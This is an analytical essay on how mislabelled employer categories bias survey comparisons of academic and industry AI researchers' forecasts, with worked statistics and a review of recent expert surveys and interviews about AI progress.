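If the mislabelled people's views are halfway between those of the two sectors, the errors hardly change the measured gap. If their views match their labels, the survey exaggerates the gap. The last row could describe professors who spend most of their time at frontier labs and expect faster progress than typical industry researchers do. The survey then understates the true gap by almost half, though it mislabels no more people than before.

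Farahat found a strong effect of this kind in 35,618 job advertisements. The language model missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. It tended to overlook brief mentions of remote work in long advertisements, which were usually for better-paid jobs. The estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too low. About two-thirds of that error came from which jobs the model missed rather than how many.

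Even if organisers look up affiliations before they see any forecasts, their errors can still be related to the forecasts. *Reflection on modern methods* (van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold, 2020) gives a medical example. People with a strong family history of a disease may remember that history better and are also more likely to fall ill later, so errors in the record are related to an illness that has not yet happened. In an AI survey, people who expect rapid progress may be keener to join a lab, and therefore more likely to have an outdated university address.

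Errors like this can even create a gap where none exists. Suppose each sector has 100 people, half of whom say 20 years and half 30. If the organisers label ten of the academics who say 20 as industry and make no other mistakes, the academic mean rises to 25.6 and the industry mean falls to 24.5, a false gap of about a year. In a simulation in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* with no true effect, random misclassification did not produce extra false positives, but misclassification related to the outcome quickly did.

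Some respondents work in neither sector. According to van Smeden and colleagues, errors among three or more categories can make some differences too large even when the errors are random. For example, if the average answer is 22 years among academics, 20 among industry researchers and 40 among staff of non-profit institutes, the true gap between academics and industry is two years. If non-profit staff make up a tenth of the people labelled academic, the academic mean rises to 23.8 years and the measured gap to 3.8.

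Gullen and colleagues took some comfort in the idea that misclassification makes a comparison conservative, since it never makes the difference within a sample look larger. They assumed two groups and random errors, and treated the error rates as exact. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, point out that bias refers to an average over many repetitions of a study. In any one survey, chance can push the measured gap above the true one, so a survey organiser can't assume the true gap is at least as large as the published one.

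### Medians and averaged curves

Surveys often report medians, which do not always follow the formula. If every academic says 30 years and every industry researcher says 20, then mislabelling 15% of one group and 10% of the other reduces the gap between the means from 10 years to 7.5 but leaves the gap between the medians at 10.

The median can also change much more than the mean. If 52% of academics say 40 years, the rest say 10, and everyone in industry says 10, the true medians are 40 and 10. With *a* at 0.15, only 44% of the people labelled academic say 40, so their median drops to 10 and the 30-year gap between the medians disappears. With *b* still at 0.10, the gap between the means falls only from 15.6 to 11.7 years. Real forecasts are less clustered, but many respondents choose round numbers, so a median can jump when a few people change groups.

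AI Impacts averages the respondents' probability curves, so the formula works for probabilities at a fixed year but not for dates at a fixed probability. Suppose the average academic gives human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050 and the average industry researcher gives it 70%. With the same labelling errors, the measured averages would be 53% and 68%, so the difference would shrink by a quarter, from 20 points to 15. The gap between the dates at which the two average curves reach 50% need not shrink by a quarter, because it depends on how steep the curves are. Answers about the chance of an event by a fixed year are therefore easier to correct than answers about its date.

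### How large a gap wrong labels can hide

For a true gap of 10 years to be measured as one year, *a* and *b* must add up to 0.9, which is close to what random labels would produce. If 80% of respondents are academics and the organisers assign labels at random, 20% of the people labelled academic are from industry and 80% of those labelled industry are academics. These shares add up to 1, so the expected measured gap is zero.

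Actual surveys are much more accurate than that. In Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 80% of respondents were recorded as academic, and at least 15% of all respondents had both an academic and an industry label. If everyone with both labels belonged in the industry group and forecast like the rest of it, and there were no other errors, *a* would be 0.19 and a 10-year gap would still be measured as 8.1 years. If the labels came from four-year-old papers, *a* would be about 0.13 at the rates in Akcigit and colleagues' payroll data, ignoring people who went back to academia.

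Unusual forecasts from the mislabelled people do not easily change this conclusion. In the groups of 100 above, even if all 15 industry people labelled academic expected human-level AI immediately, the measured gap between the means would be 4.5 years. So if a survey with reasonably careful labels finds a gap of one year, wrong labels alone are unlikely to have shrunk it from ten years. They could more easily shrink a true gap from three years to two, which a small survey could not distinguish from zero.

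### Tied academics as a third group

The formula requires everyone to have a true sector. Van Smeden and colleagues make a similar assumption, that the data imperfectly record an agreed reality. But the organisers could know everything about Ines Halloran's chair, her two days a week at a lab and her shares, and still disagree about which sector she belongs to. Treating academics with company ties as a separate group is more informative.

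Consider 70 untied academics with a mean forecast of 30 years, 30 tied academics with a mean of 18, and 70 industry researchers with a mean of 15. The sector gap depends on what the organisers do with the tied academics:

| Treatment of the 30 tied academics | Academic mean | Industry mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as academics | 26.4 | 15 | 11.4 |
| Count half of each person in both groups | 27.9 | 15.5 | 12.4 |
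| Count them as industry researchers | 30 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Leave them out | 30 | 15 | 15 |

The labels in every row are correct, and the forecasts are the same throughout. The first row compares people who hold university posts with everyone else, which may be what a university president wants to know. The last row compares people who have no company ties with people who work for companies, so it is the best test of whether independent academics think differently.

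Write *U* for the mean of the untied academics, *T* for the tied and *I* for industry. If tied academics make up a share *t* of the academic group, the gap in the first row is:

(*U* − *I*) − *t*(*U* − *T*)

In this example, the measured difference is 15 − 0.3 × 12, or 11.4 years. If 60% of the academics had ties, it would be 7.8 years. If all of them did, it would be three years, the difference between tied academics and industry researchers, and the survey would include no untied academics for comparison.

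In this example, counting the tied academics as industry researchers distorts the 15-year gap less than counting them as academics, but only because their forecasts are closer to those of industry. If their mean forecast were 28 years instead of 18, the gap would be 14.4 years with them in the academic group and 11.1 with them in the industry group. An organiser who doesn't know what tied academics think can't tell which rule distorts the gap less. Publishing the mean for each of the three groups avoids the choice and lets readers combine the groups as they like.

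A more elaborate option is to give each person a probability of belonging to each group. *A Group Comparison Test under Uncertain Group Membership* (Bauer, Folster and colleagues, 2021) adapts the standard *t*-test, which compares two means, to work with such probabilities. In the paper's simulations, the adapted test detected true differences more often than a test that first assigned everyone to their more likely group.

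In this method, a 40% probability of being in industry means that someone belongs to one group or the other and we don't know which. It is better suited to a respondent who gave a personal email address and skipped the question about employers than to Halloran, who belongs to both groups. Bauer and colleagues warn that the method does not apply when a comparison really involves three groups. Halloran therefore shouldn't be entered as 40% industry just because she spends two days in five at the lab. If all 30 tied academics in the example were entered that way, the method would estimate a gap of 14.6 years.

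### The cost in statistical power

Attenuation also makes a real gap harder to detect. A test's power is its chance of finding a gap of a given size when one exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. With *n* people in each group, the smallest gap they can detect on those terms, measured in standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual forecasts spread), is about:

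(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

With 75 people per group, roughly the size of the computer science and industry groups in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, this comes to 0.46 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 20 years, the gap must be about nine years. The figure rises to 0.57 standard deviations if the 150 people are split unequally, into 120 academics and 30 industry researchers.

If labelling errors shrink the measured gap to three-quarters of its true size, the true gap must be 0.46 / 0.75, or about 0.61 standard deviations, to keep an 80% chance of detection. That is around 12 years instead of nine. If the true gap is 0.46, power falls from 80% to about 56%. Restoring 80% power takes 1 / 0.75² = 1.78 times as many people, or about 134 in each group.

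The cost rises faster and faster as the errors increase:

| *a* + *b* | A 10-year gap reads as | Detectable true gap with 75 per group, in standard deviations | Sample needed to restore power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 0.46 | The original size |
| 0.10 | 9 years | 0.51 | 1.23 times |
| 0.25 | 7.5 years | 0.61 | 1.78 times |
| 0.50 | 5 years | 0.92 | 4 times |
| 0.90 | 1 year | 4.6 | 100 times |

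These figures slightly understate the effect of wrong labels, because mixing the sectors also widens the spread of forecasts within each labelled group. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* reports a similar acceleration for a clinical trial, though the errors there were in the outcome rather than the groups.

A larger sample restores power but does not remove the bias. In the earlier example, a true gap of 10 years is measured as 7.5, with a standard deviation of 20 years. With 75 people per group, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 13.9 years, which is wide but includes the true gap. With 1,000 per group, it runs from 5.7 to 9.3 and excludes it. Farahat found the same problem in the job advertisements, where the interval based on the language model's labels never contained the correct value in 200 resamples as large as the full dataset.

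### Correcting for known errors

If the organisers know *a* and *b*, and mislabelled people forecast like their true sector, they can divide the measured gap by (1 − *a* − *b*). In the first example, 7.5 / 0.75 gives back the 10 years. They can also recover each sector's mean. If *L* is the mean of those labelled academic and *M* the mean of those labelled industry, then:

*A* = [(1 − *b*)*L* − *aM*] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

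*I* = [(1 − *a*)*M* − *bL*] / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *L* at 28.5 and *M* at 21, these give 30 and 20. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) presents a more general correction of this type for regression models. It requires the error probabilities but not any individual's true category.

Dividing the gap by 0.75 enlarges its margin of error by the same factor, so a result that was not significant before the correction is still not significant afterwards. Bauer and colleagues show the same for their test, where rescaling the membership probabilities changes the estimated gap but not the test statistic. Gullen and colleagues were therefore mistaken in believing that such a correction would also recover the lost power without a larger sample.

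To estimate *a* and *b*, organisers can check a random part of the sample more thoroughly, as Gullen and colleagues proposed. Suppose they interview 100 people labelled academic and 100 labelled industry about their jobs, and find that 15 of the first group and 10 of the second are mislabelled. Because these samples are small, *a* + *b* could plausibly be between 0.16 and 0.34. The corrected gap would then be between 8.9 and 11.4 years, before allowing for sampling error in the measured gap of 7.5 years.

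Survey organisers need to check the labels in both the academic and industry groups. Farahat notes that researchers usually verify only the cases a classifier has picked out. In the job data, that check would have made the label look very accurate, even though it missed more than half of the remote jobs. Similarly, a survey organiser who checked only that everyone labelled industry had a company job would miss any company staff labelled academic. The people checking the labels should not see the forecasts. In Farahat's study, a reader who could see the salaries seemed to judge remote status partly by pay, though the evidence for this was not conclusive.

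The organisers can also use the checked sample to correct for mislabelled people who have unusual views. In a simplified version of Farahat's method, they calculate the gap in that sample with the original labels and again with the corrected ones. If the results are 7 and 9.8 years, they add the difference of 2.8 to the full survey's 7.5 and get 10.3. This does not require mislabelled people to resemble anyone else, but the checked sample must be large enough to measure the difference well.

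More complicated corrections rely on a statistical model of who gets the wrong label, and that model may be wrong. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) tested a correction whose model omitted a variable related to both the errors and the outcome. The correction brought one estimate close to the truth but left another clearly biased. Omitting career stage could cause the same problem in an AI survey if students are more likely than professors to have a misleading internship address and also make different forecasts.

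Organisers can still give bounds on the true gap without knowing the exact error rates. If they are confident that *a* is at most 0.20 and *b* at most 0.15, and the errors are random, a measured gap of 7.5 years implies a true gap between 7.5 and 11.5, leaving aside sampling error. Bollinger proved in 1996 that the data can be used to set limits on the true relationship even when the error rates are unknown. Frazis and Loewenstein give a simple way to calculate bounds under fairly weak assumptions in *Estimating Linear Regressions with Mismeasured, Possibly Endogenous, Binary Explanatory Variables*.

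A second piece of information about each person can sometimes take the place of known error rates. *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification* (Mahajan, 2006) shows that the true relationship can be recovered using an additional variable correlated with true group membership. *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Misclassification* (Lewbel, 2007) reaches a similar result for treatment effects. Both results require further conditions, which might not hold if the two pieces of information are an email domain and the address on a paper. These labels often go out of date at the same time when someone changes jobs, and neither would reveal that a professor owns shares in a lab.

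## What surveys find when they compare the sectors

In August and September 2025, two teams asked people at universities and AI companies about the future of AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveyed 277 experts, as part of a longer series, and found hardly any differences between groups. The other interviewed 25 people and described a divide between frontier labs and academia. Two other large surveys, one about attitudes to AI and one about its economic effects, found mostly small differences. None of the four studies separately reports the views of academics without industry ties.

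### Surveys before 2025

Earlier surveys focused more on other characteristics than on employers. Murphy and colleagues summarise two of them. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, people who worked on theoretical AI were more likely to reply and to worry about AI's effects. In the 2016 round of the AI Impacts survey, respondents tended to have fewer citations and less time in the field, and such people were more optimistic about when human-level AI would arrive. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect in the 2023 round, so a difference in one survey may not appear in the next.

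Grace and colleagues looked up the employers of 369 respondents to the 2023 survey, which would allow a rough comparison of forecasts between sectors. If 15% of the 369 worked in industry, and 62% answered the questions on high-level machine intelligence, as in the survey as a whole, there would be about 34 industry researchers and 195 others. Samples of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation, or ten years if the standard deviation is 20 years.

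### The 408 comparisons

Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers on 68 forecasts in which one direction clearly means faster AI progress. They compared all six pairs of groups on each forecast, making 408 comparisons. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks both groups' answers together and checks whether one group's answers tend to rank higher.

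Of the 408 results, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. Murphy and colleagues call this "similar to what you would expect from chance" and conclude that the four groups largely predict the same future. They say this raises questions about the popular belief that economists doubt AI progress while company employees expect a lot of it.

Chance alone would produce about 20 significant results in 408 tests at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. On that simple calculation, at least some of the groups differ.

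However, the tests are far from independent. The first three surveys had only five or six questions each, but the organisers test each date and percentile separately. Their question about self-driving cars' share of ride-hailing trips covers two dates and three percentiles, which makes six tests for every pair of groups, and a question about AI-discovered drugs makes nine. Someone who gives a high middle estimate for 2030 will usually give a high upper estimate too, so significant results tend to come in clusters. Each group also appears in three pairs, so an unusual industry group would produce differences in all three.

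If the tests effectively came in blocks of six that succeeded or failed together, the total would still average 20, but its standard deviation would rise from 4.4 to about 11. A total of 32 would then be only about one standard deviation above average, which is not unusual. The claim that the total resembles chance is therefore defensible, but only because the tests are related, and the 7.8% alone doesn't establish it.

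A bigger problem for comparing sectors is that only 68 of the 408 comparisons are between computer scientists and industry staff. The other 340 involve economists, policy researchers or both. The paper doesn't break down the 32 significant results by pair. Chance would produce three or four among the 68. If 15 were significant, the two groups would differ on more than a fifth of the forecasts, and the overall total could still be 32.

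Counting significant results also ignores the direction of the differences. Suppose industry staff predicted faster progress in 60 of the 68 forecasts, but never by enough to be significant. The count would be zero, yet the pattern would suggest a small real difference.

Murphy and colleagues do report which group predicted more progress when they compare all the experts with superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Superforecasters predicted significantly less progress than the experts in 26% of the forecasts and significantly more in 4%. These differences were significant even with only 60 superforecasters, so the panel is large enough to detect moderate gaps between groups. Differences among the four expert groups are probably smaller on average, although one pair could be an exception.

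### How large a gap the panel could miss

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's second survey, counts 63 computer scientists and 57 industry professionals. With groups of that size, the sectors must differ by about 0.51 standard deviations for a comparison to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

Respondents to that survey also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous, hard math problems. The report's text describes all categories of experts as giving largely similar answers, but individual experts disagreed widely. For 2040, the median was 60%, and the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 81%, which suggests a standard deviation of around 30 percentage points. With that much variation, the test would probably have missed a 10-point difference between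 the sectors.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between groups have less statistical power because each group is only part of the sample. They are less careful in their summary, where they write that there are "no systematic differences" between the groups' predictions. They showed only that they did not detect any, so there could still be small or moderate differences.

The panel's reports on individual surveys include statistical comparisons by expert category, so an analyst could examine computer scientists and industry staff separately. For each test, the organisers calculate Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random member of one group gives a higher answer than a random member of the other, minus the reverse chance. On self-driving cars in 2030, the delta between superforecasters and experts was 0.37, a fairly large difference. The average delta over the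 68 forecasts, with a margin of error that allows for related questions, would be much more informative about how the sectors differ than the number of significant results.

### The panel's surveys in 2026

The published highlights of the panel's spring 2026 surveys combine all experts into one group. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts also gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid.

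Breaking the answers down by sector would be especially useful for these questions, because a commercial motive would lower company researchers' forecasts of harm. The pooled median can't show whether that happens.

Another difficulty is that respondents have to predict one another's opinions to answer some of the panel's questions. In its survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that human-level AI exists, not when it would arrive. A lab researcher who expects it in 2029 might answer 2035 because she thinks the panel's economists will take longer to be convinced. An academic who expects it in 2055 might answer 2050 because he thinks most of the panel has a lower bar for human-level AI than he does. Their answers would be 15 years apart, while their own expectations are 26 years apart.

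The panel's 2025 question about slow, moderate or rapid AI progress has the same form. Respondents predicted what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Because this is the panel's broadest question about AI capabilities, a gap in personal beliefs might appear there, but asking respondents to predict the panel's answers makes that less likely.

The survey most relevant to frontier labs is probably the one from November and December 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute designed it to collect forecasts about whether AI that helps develop AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities. The 25 interviewees discussed the same question, so the survey's results by sector would be the closest large-scale check on the interviews.

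### A large survey of attitudes

Small group sizes were less of a problem for the University College London survey, which O'Donovan and colleagues ran in summer 2024 and published in March 2026. If about 800 of its 4,260 respondents worked for companies, it could detect sector differences of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The team mostly asked about attitudes and did not ask for dates or probabilities.

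The differences for which the paper gives percentages are small:

| Answer | Academic researchers | Company researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% | 43% |
| Hype is my greatest worry about AI | 4% | 7% |
| The effect on jobs is my greatest worry | 7% | 9% |
| Environmental damage is my greatest worry | 2% | 0% |

Company researchers were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, the sector difference that O'Donovan and colleagues put first. Researchers in the two sectors had similar views on whether most people understand those risks and whether computer scientists are the best people to judge them.

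The paper reports no significant difference on training data, although a gap of four percentage points is close to the borderline in a sample this large. The three worries in the table come from an open-ended question asking respondents for the one thing that worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. If they tested all 51 for a sector difference, two or three significant results would be expected by chance.

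The differences on hype and the environment seem too strong to be due to chance, with a reported p-value of 0.00002 each. But the paper gives the same p-value for a comparison on privacy between two other groups, so at least one of these figures may be a copying error. It gives no p-value for the difference on jobs, which is small enough to be due to chance.

Company researchers named hype as their main worry more often than academics did, which is a little surprising. Among respondents who did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who did. If most company researchers had thought AGI was inevitable, they would probably have named hype less often than academics did. It may be that few of them worked at frontier labs, or that company researchers have to deal with customers who expect too much.

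These answers are hard to turn into forecasts. Two people with opposite expectations about progress could both agree that the public worries too much, one because he thinks AI is safe and the other because he thinks powerful AI is a long way off. The closest question to a forecast was whether AGI is inevitable. Of all respondents, 51% believed it is, but the paper's section on sector differences does not cover that question.

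### Economists and AI company staff

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts from academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, somewhat faster than most official and private forecasts. Differences between the groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

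Group membership can explain little of the variation in forecasts even when the difference between groups is large enough to matter. For example, two groups of equal size might have average forecasts ten years apart, each with a standard deviation of 20 years. Each group's average is five years from the overall average, so the variance between groups is 5², or 25, while the variance within groups is 20², or 400. Group membership then accounts for only about 6% of the total variance, although many readers would consider a ten-year gap important.

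The sample also included few company staff. A summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* lists 69 economists but 52 industry and policy experts combined. If half of those 52 worked for companies, a comparison with the economists would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.64 standard deviations or more.

The academics in this study are economists, while the company staff work at organisations that build frontier models. If the two groups disagree, their training could be the reason rather than their employers. If they agree, an effect of working for a company could have offset an effect of being an economist. The study is therefore weak evidence on whether computer scientists at universities and labs have different expectations.

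So far, the survey's method is more useful for comparing sectors than its results are. Respondents estimated the probability of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy under each scenario. From these answers, Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagree about how soon such AI will exist.

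Two groups can predict the same economic growth while disagreeing about how likely rapid AI progress is. For example, company staff might give rapid progress a 50% chance and expect 3% growth if it happens and 2% if it does not. Economists might give it a 25% chance and expect 4% growth if it happens and 2% if it does not. Both groups would predict average growth of 2.5%, so a survey of growth forecasts alone would not show that company staff think rapid progress is twice as likely.

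### Interviews with frontier lab staff

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers. Seven worked at frontier labs (the study's term for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits.

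Most of the frontier lab staff thought there was already a clear path to AI systems that can do AI research, and expected steady improvements to be enough. Academics were spread across the range of opinion, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Former lab staff had mixed views.

Some researchers did not fit this pattern. A professor said he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so.

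The interviewees also agreed on a good deal. Seventeen of the 25 described a similar progression, from AI that helps with programming to AI that does research by itself, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. They disagreed mainly about how far present methods can go and how quickly.

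Frontier lab staff also seem to discuss the subject more. All seven said that their colleagues regularly talked about AI improving itself and that their employers encouraged this. Academics often said they had given it little thought, and one PhD student said that raising it at a university could make a person look like a crackpot. Some academics may therefore have been giving a first reaction, while the lab staff had gone over their arguments many times.

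### Weak points of the interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to take part. They found seven through publications on subjects such as self-improving AI, eight through conference workshops, and ten through other interviewees and contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

This recruitment method could have made the divide look either smaller or larger than it is. Academics who publish on self-improving AI probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, so a typical academic's views might be further from those of lab researchers. But the interviewers also asked people to recommend others who might disagree with them, which would bring in more extreme views. Six of the nine academics were PhD students or postdoctoral researchers, while everyone from the frontier labs was a research scientist, so some of the apparent difference between sectors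 may be due to seniority.

The first author developed the categories for the analysis alone. Field and colleagues gave the transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to classify each person on questions such as whether the path was clear, with "unsure" as an option. They did not measure agreement between coders. They had removed names and made employers less specific, but a transcript could still have revealed that the speaker worked at a lab. Claude might then have classified an ambiguous answer as more confident than the same answer from an academic.

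With so few people, even a large difference would be weak evidence. Suppose six of the seven lab researchers (86%) and three of the nine academics (33%) saw a clear path. If the two groups really have the same views, the probability of a difference at least this large is 6% by Fisher's exact test, which is suitable for very small groups, and that is just above the usual 5% threshold.

Some of the evidence is what people in one sector said about the other. One lab researcher thought academics were less aware of these issues than many politicians and members of the public. Such remarks show that lab staff believe there is a divide, but not what academics think.

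The interviews are also more than a year old. Several interviewees judged progress by the length of software tasks that AI could complete. They put that length at one to two hours at the time and looked ahead to 40-hour projects. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models could manage up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. Some of the academics who saw major obstacles in 2025 may have changed their minds since.

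### Why the interviews and the surveys differ

Sample size explains part of the difference in results. Twenty-five interviews can suggest a divide that a larger group would not show, and the panel could easily miss a moderate one. But sample size probably does not explain all of it, because the University College London survey had thousands of respondents and still found only small differences on most topics. Timing does not explain the difference either, since the panel's second survey and the interviews took place in the same weeks.

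Another possible explanation is that most people in the surveys' industry groups don't work at frontier labs. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work at one of five leading AI companies. If the other 56 gave the same average forecast as panelists outside industry, and those 20 expected human-level AI ten years earlier, the industry average would be only 2.6 years earlier.

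The next table shows roughly how many of the 408 comparisons would then be significant, assuming a standard deviation of 20 years, the group sizes from the panel's second survey, and no differences among computer scientists, economists and policy researchers.

| How much earlier the lab staff's forecasts are | How much earlier the industry average is | Expected significant results out of 408 |
|---|---|---|
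| 0 years | 0 years | 20 |
| 5 years | 1.3 years | 24 |
| 10 years | 2.6 years | 34 |
| 20 years | 5.3 years | 75 |

The actual total was 32. This fits well with a ten-year difference between frontier lab staff and everyone else, but because the tests are related, it also fits with no difference. It is hard to reconcile with a 20-year difference on most questions. So the panel's results are evidence against a very large divide, but they don't contradict the interviews if the divide is moderate and limited to frontier labs.

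The questions differed as well. Many of the panel's forecasts are about topics such as electricity use, ride-hailing and sales of new drugs, which depend on construction, prices and regulators as well as on AI. A lab researcher and a professor who disagree about automated AI research may have no reason to disagree about ride-hailing in 2030. Panel respondents also saw past figures and background information before answering. This probably pulls their answers towards the same starting point, although it would reduce disagreement within each sector as well as between them. Interviewees had no such figures and described the future in their own words.

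O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A breakdown of that answer by employer would be easier to compare with the interviews than forecasts about electricity are.

The broad industry groups and the different questions are both plausible explanations, and these studies can't separate them. The interview study is the only one that reports frontier lab staff separately, and the only one that covers automated AI research at length. Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the same frontier lab staff and academics both kinds of question. If the two groups differed only on automated research, the type of question would be the main reason. If they also differed on electricity and taxis, the broad industry groups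 in the surveys have probably obscured the difference.

The panel currently has too few frontier lab staff for this. A comparison of 20 lab staff with 76 computer scientists would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.7 standard deviations, or 14 years in the example above. The panel would need about 53 lab staff to have the same chance of detecting a ten-year gap.

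## Whether ties bring forecasts together or hide a difference

Several surveys have found only a small gap between academic and industry forecasts. The sectors may never have differed much, or they may have differed until company ties brought their forecasts together. A large difference may also persist without showing up in surveys, or sector may be the wrong way to divide researchers. More than one of these explanations can be partly true, but they imply different patterns in the forecasts of academics with different kinds of company ties.

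### The sectors never differed much

People in both sectors mostly trained at universities, read the same papers and use the same public models. Knowing a company's secrets may help a lot in forecasting next year's products but little in forecasting 2045. If so, a long-range forecast should depend less on a researcher's employer than on their general outlook, which varies widely in both sectors.

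*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* offers some support. When academic economists estimated the probability of slow AI progress by 2030, the middle half of their answers ran from about 17% to 60%. The range was almost identical for company staff and policy researchers, whom the study combines. Only 27 of those 52 people worked at companies, so the combined range could hide a difference between company staff and academic economists.

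The interviews with frontier lab staff are harder to reconcile with the explanation that the sectors never differed. Anyone who accepts it has to treat the divide over automated AI research as an accident of a small sample or as peculiar to that topic.

Murphy and colleagues note that the teams behind the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers and the 2022 AI Impacts survey matched some respondents to answers they had given in 2016. Someone with access to those records could sort the 2016 answers by employer at the time and see whether academic and industry forecasts already differed. But many professors had company ties by then, so the 2016 answers are not a clean baseline.

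### Ties brought forecasts together

For ties to have caused forecasts to converge, the sectors' forecasts must once have differed, and ties must involve something that changes forecasts, such as information, beliefs or a financial interest. The effect must also have reached academics without ties, perhaps through colleagues and students, or only tied academics' forecasts would have changed. Finally, forecasts must have converged more than they would have through public events alone.

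That last condition is the hardest to establish, because almost all forecasts have moved. According to 80,000 Hours, every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates in recent years. Groups can also converge without anyone changing jobs. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to rate how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

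The gap between the two groups' forecasts halved in about nine months, from 0.36 to 0.17. The same people answered both times, so a change in who responded can't explain this. The gap most likely narrowed because both groups were watching the same public events. Panel members can also see how their forecasts compare with everyone else's, which may have brought the groups closer together.

There is also some evidence that exchanging arguments changes few minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They read, wrote and talked for eight weeks, and by the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics'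 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting from politicians and the public rather than to the project.

The organisers chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so typical researchers may be easier to persuade. The dispute was also about catastrophe rather than the speed of AI progress. Both groups gave a probability of around 90% that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Eight weeks of discussion is also very different from several years in a job. Participants on both sides said they would find it very informative if their peers changed their minds, which suggests that trusted colleagues at a lab might persuade researchers who are unmoved by an opponent's arguments.

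*Why They Disagree* (2025) suggests why shared information might not bring forecasts together. The study sorts the premises behind opposing views of AI risk on a popular podcast into types such as factual and causal. Causal premises, about what leads to what, made up 29% of all premises but 40% of the root disagreements about existential risk. Factual premises made up 39% of all premises but only 19% of those root disagreements. If researchers resemble podcast guests in this respect, a professor could learn many facts from a company and still disagree with its staff about what will result from them.

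### A difference persists but surveys miss it

Here the claim is that untied academics and frontier lab staff really do expect different things, and that several ordinary problems with surveys combine to hide it. Suppose untied academics expect human-level AI in 27 years, tied academics in 20, frontier lab staff in 15 and other company staff in 25. Suppose also that 30% of academics have ties, a quarter of company staff work at frontier labs, and wrong labels shrink the gap by a further quarter:

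| Comparison | Gap in years |
|---|---|
| Untied academics and frontier lab staff | 12 |
| All academics and frontier lab staff | 9.9 |
| All academics and all company staff | 2.4 |
| All academics and all company staff, with wrong labels | 1.8 |

A survey with 75 people in each sector would probably miss a gap of 1.8 years. In this example, the gap shrinks mostly because the industry group is broad, which removes 7.5 years. Academics' company ties remove about two years, and wrong labels remove less than one. So a survey could hide a large difference even if academics had no company ties.

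This explanation can fit almost any result, because someone who believes in a large difference can always blame the survey for not finding it. To test it fairly, organisers would have to compare academics without industry ties with frontier lab staff, and decide beforehand how small a gap would count as no real difference. If they chose three years, and forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 years, they would need at least 340 people in each group for the 95% confidence interval to extend no more than three years either side of the estimated gap. That may be more frontier lab researchers than any survey has reached.

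### Sector is the wrong variable

Researchers' forecasts may differ mainly because only some of them have used unreleased models, or because they already held different beliefs about advanced AI. Whether they work in academia or industry would then matter only as far as it is related to that experience or those beliefs.

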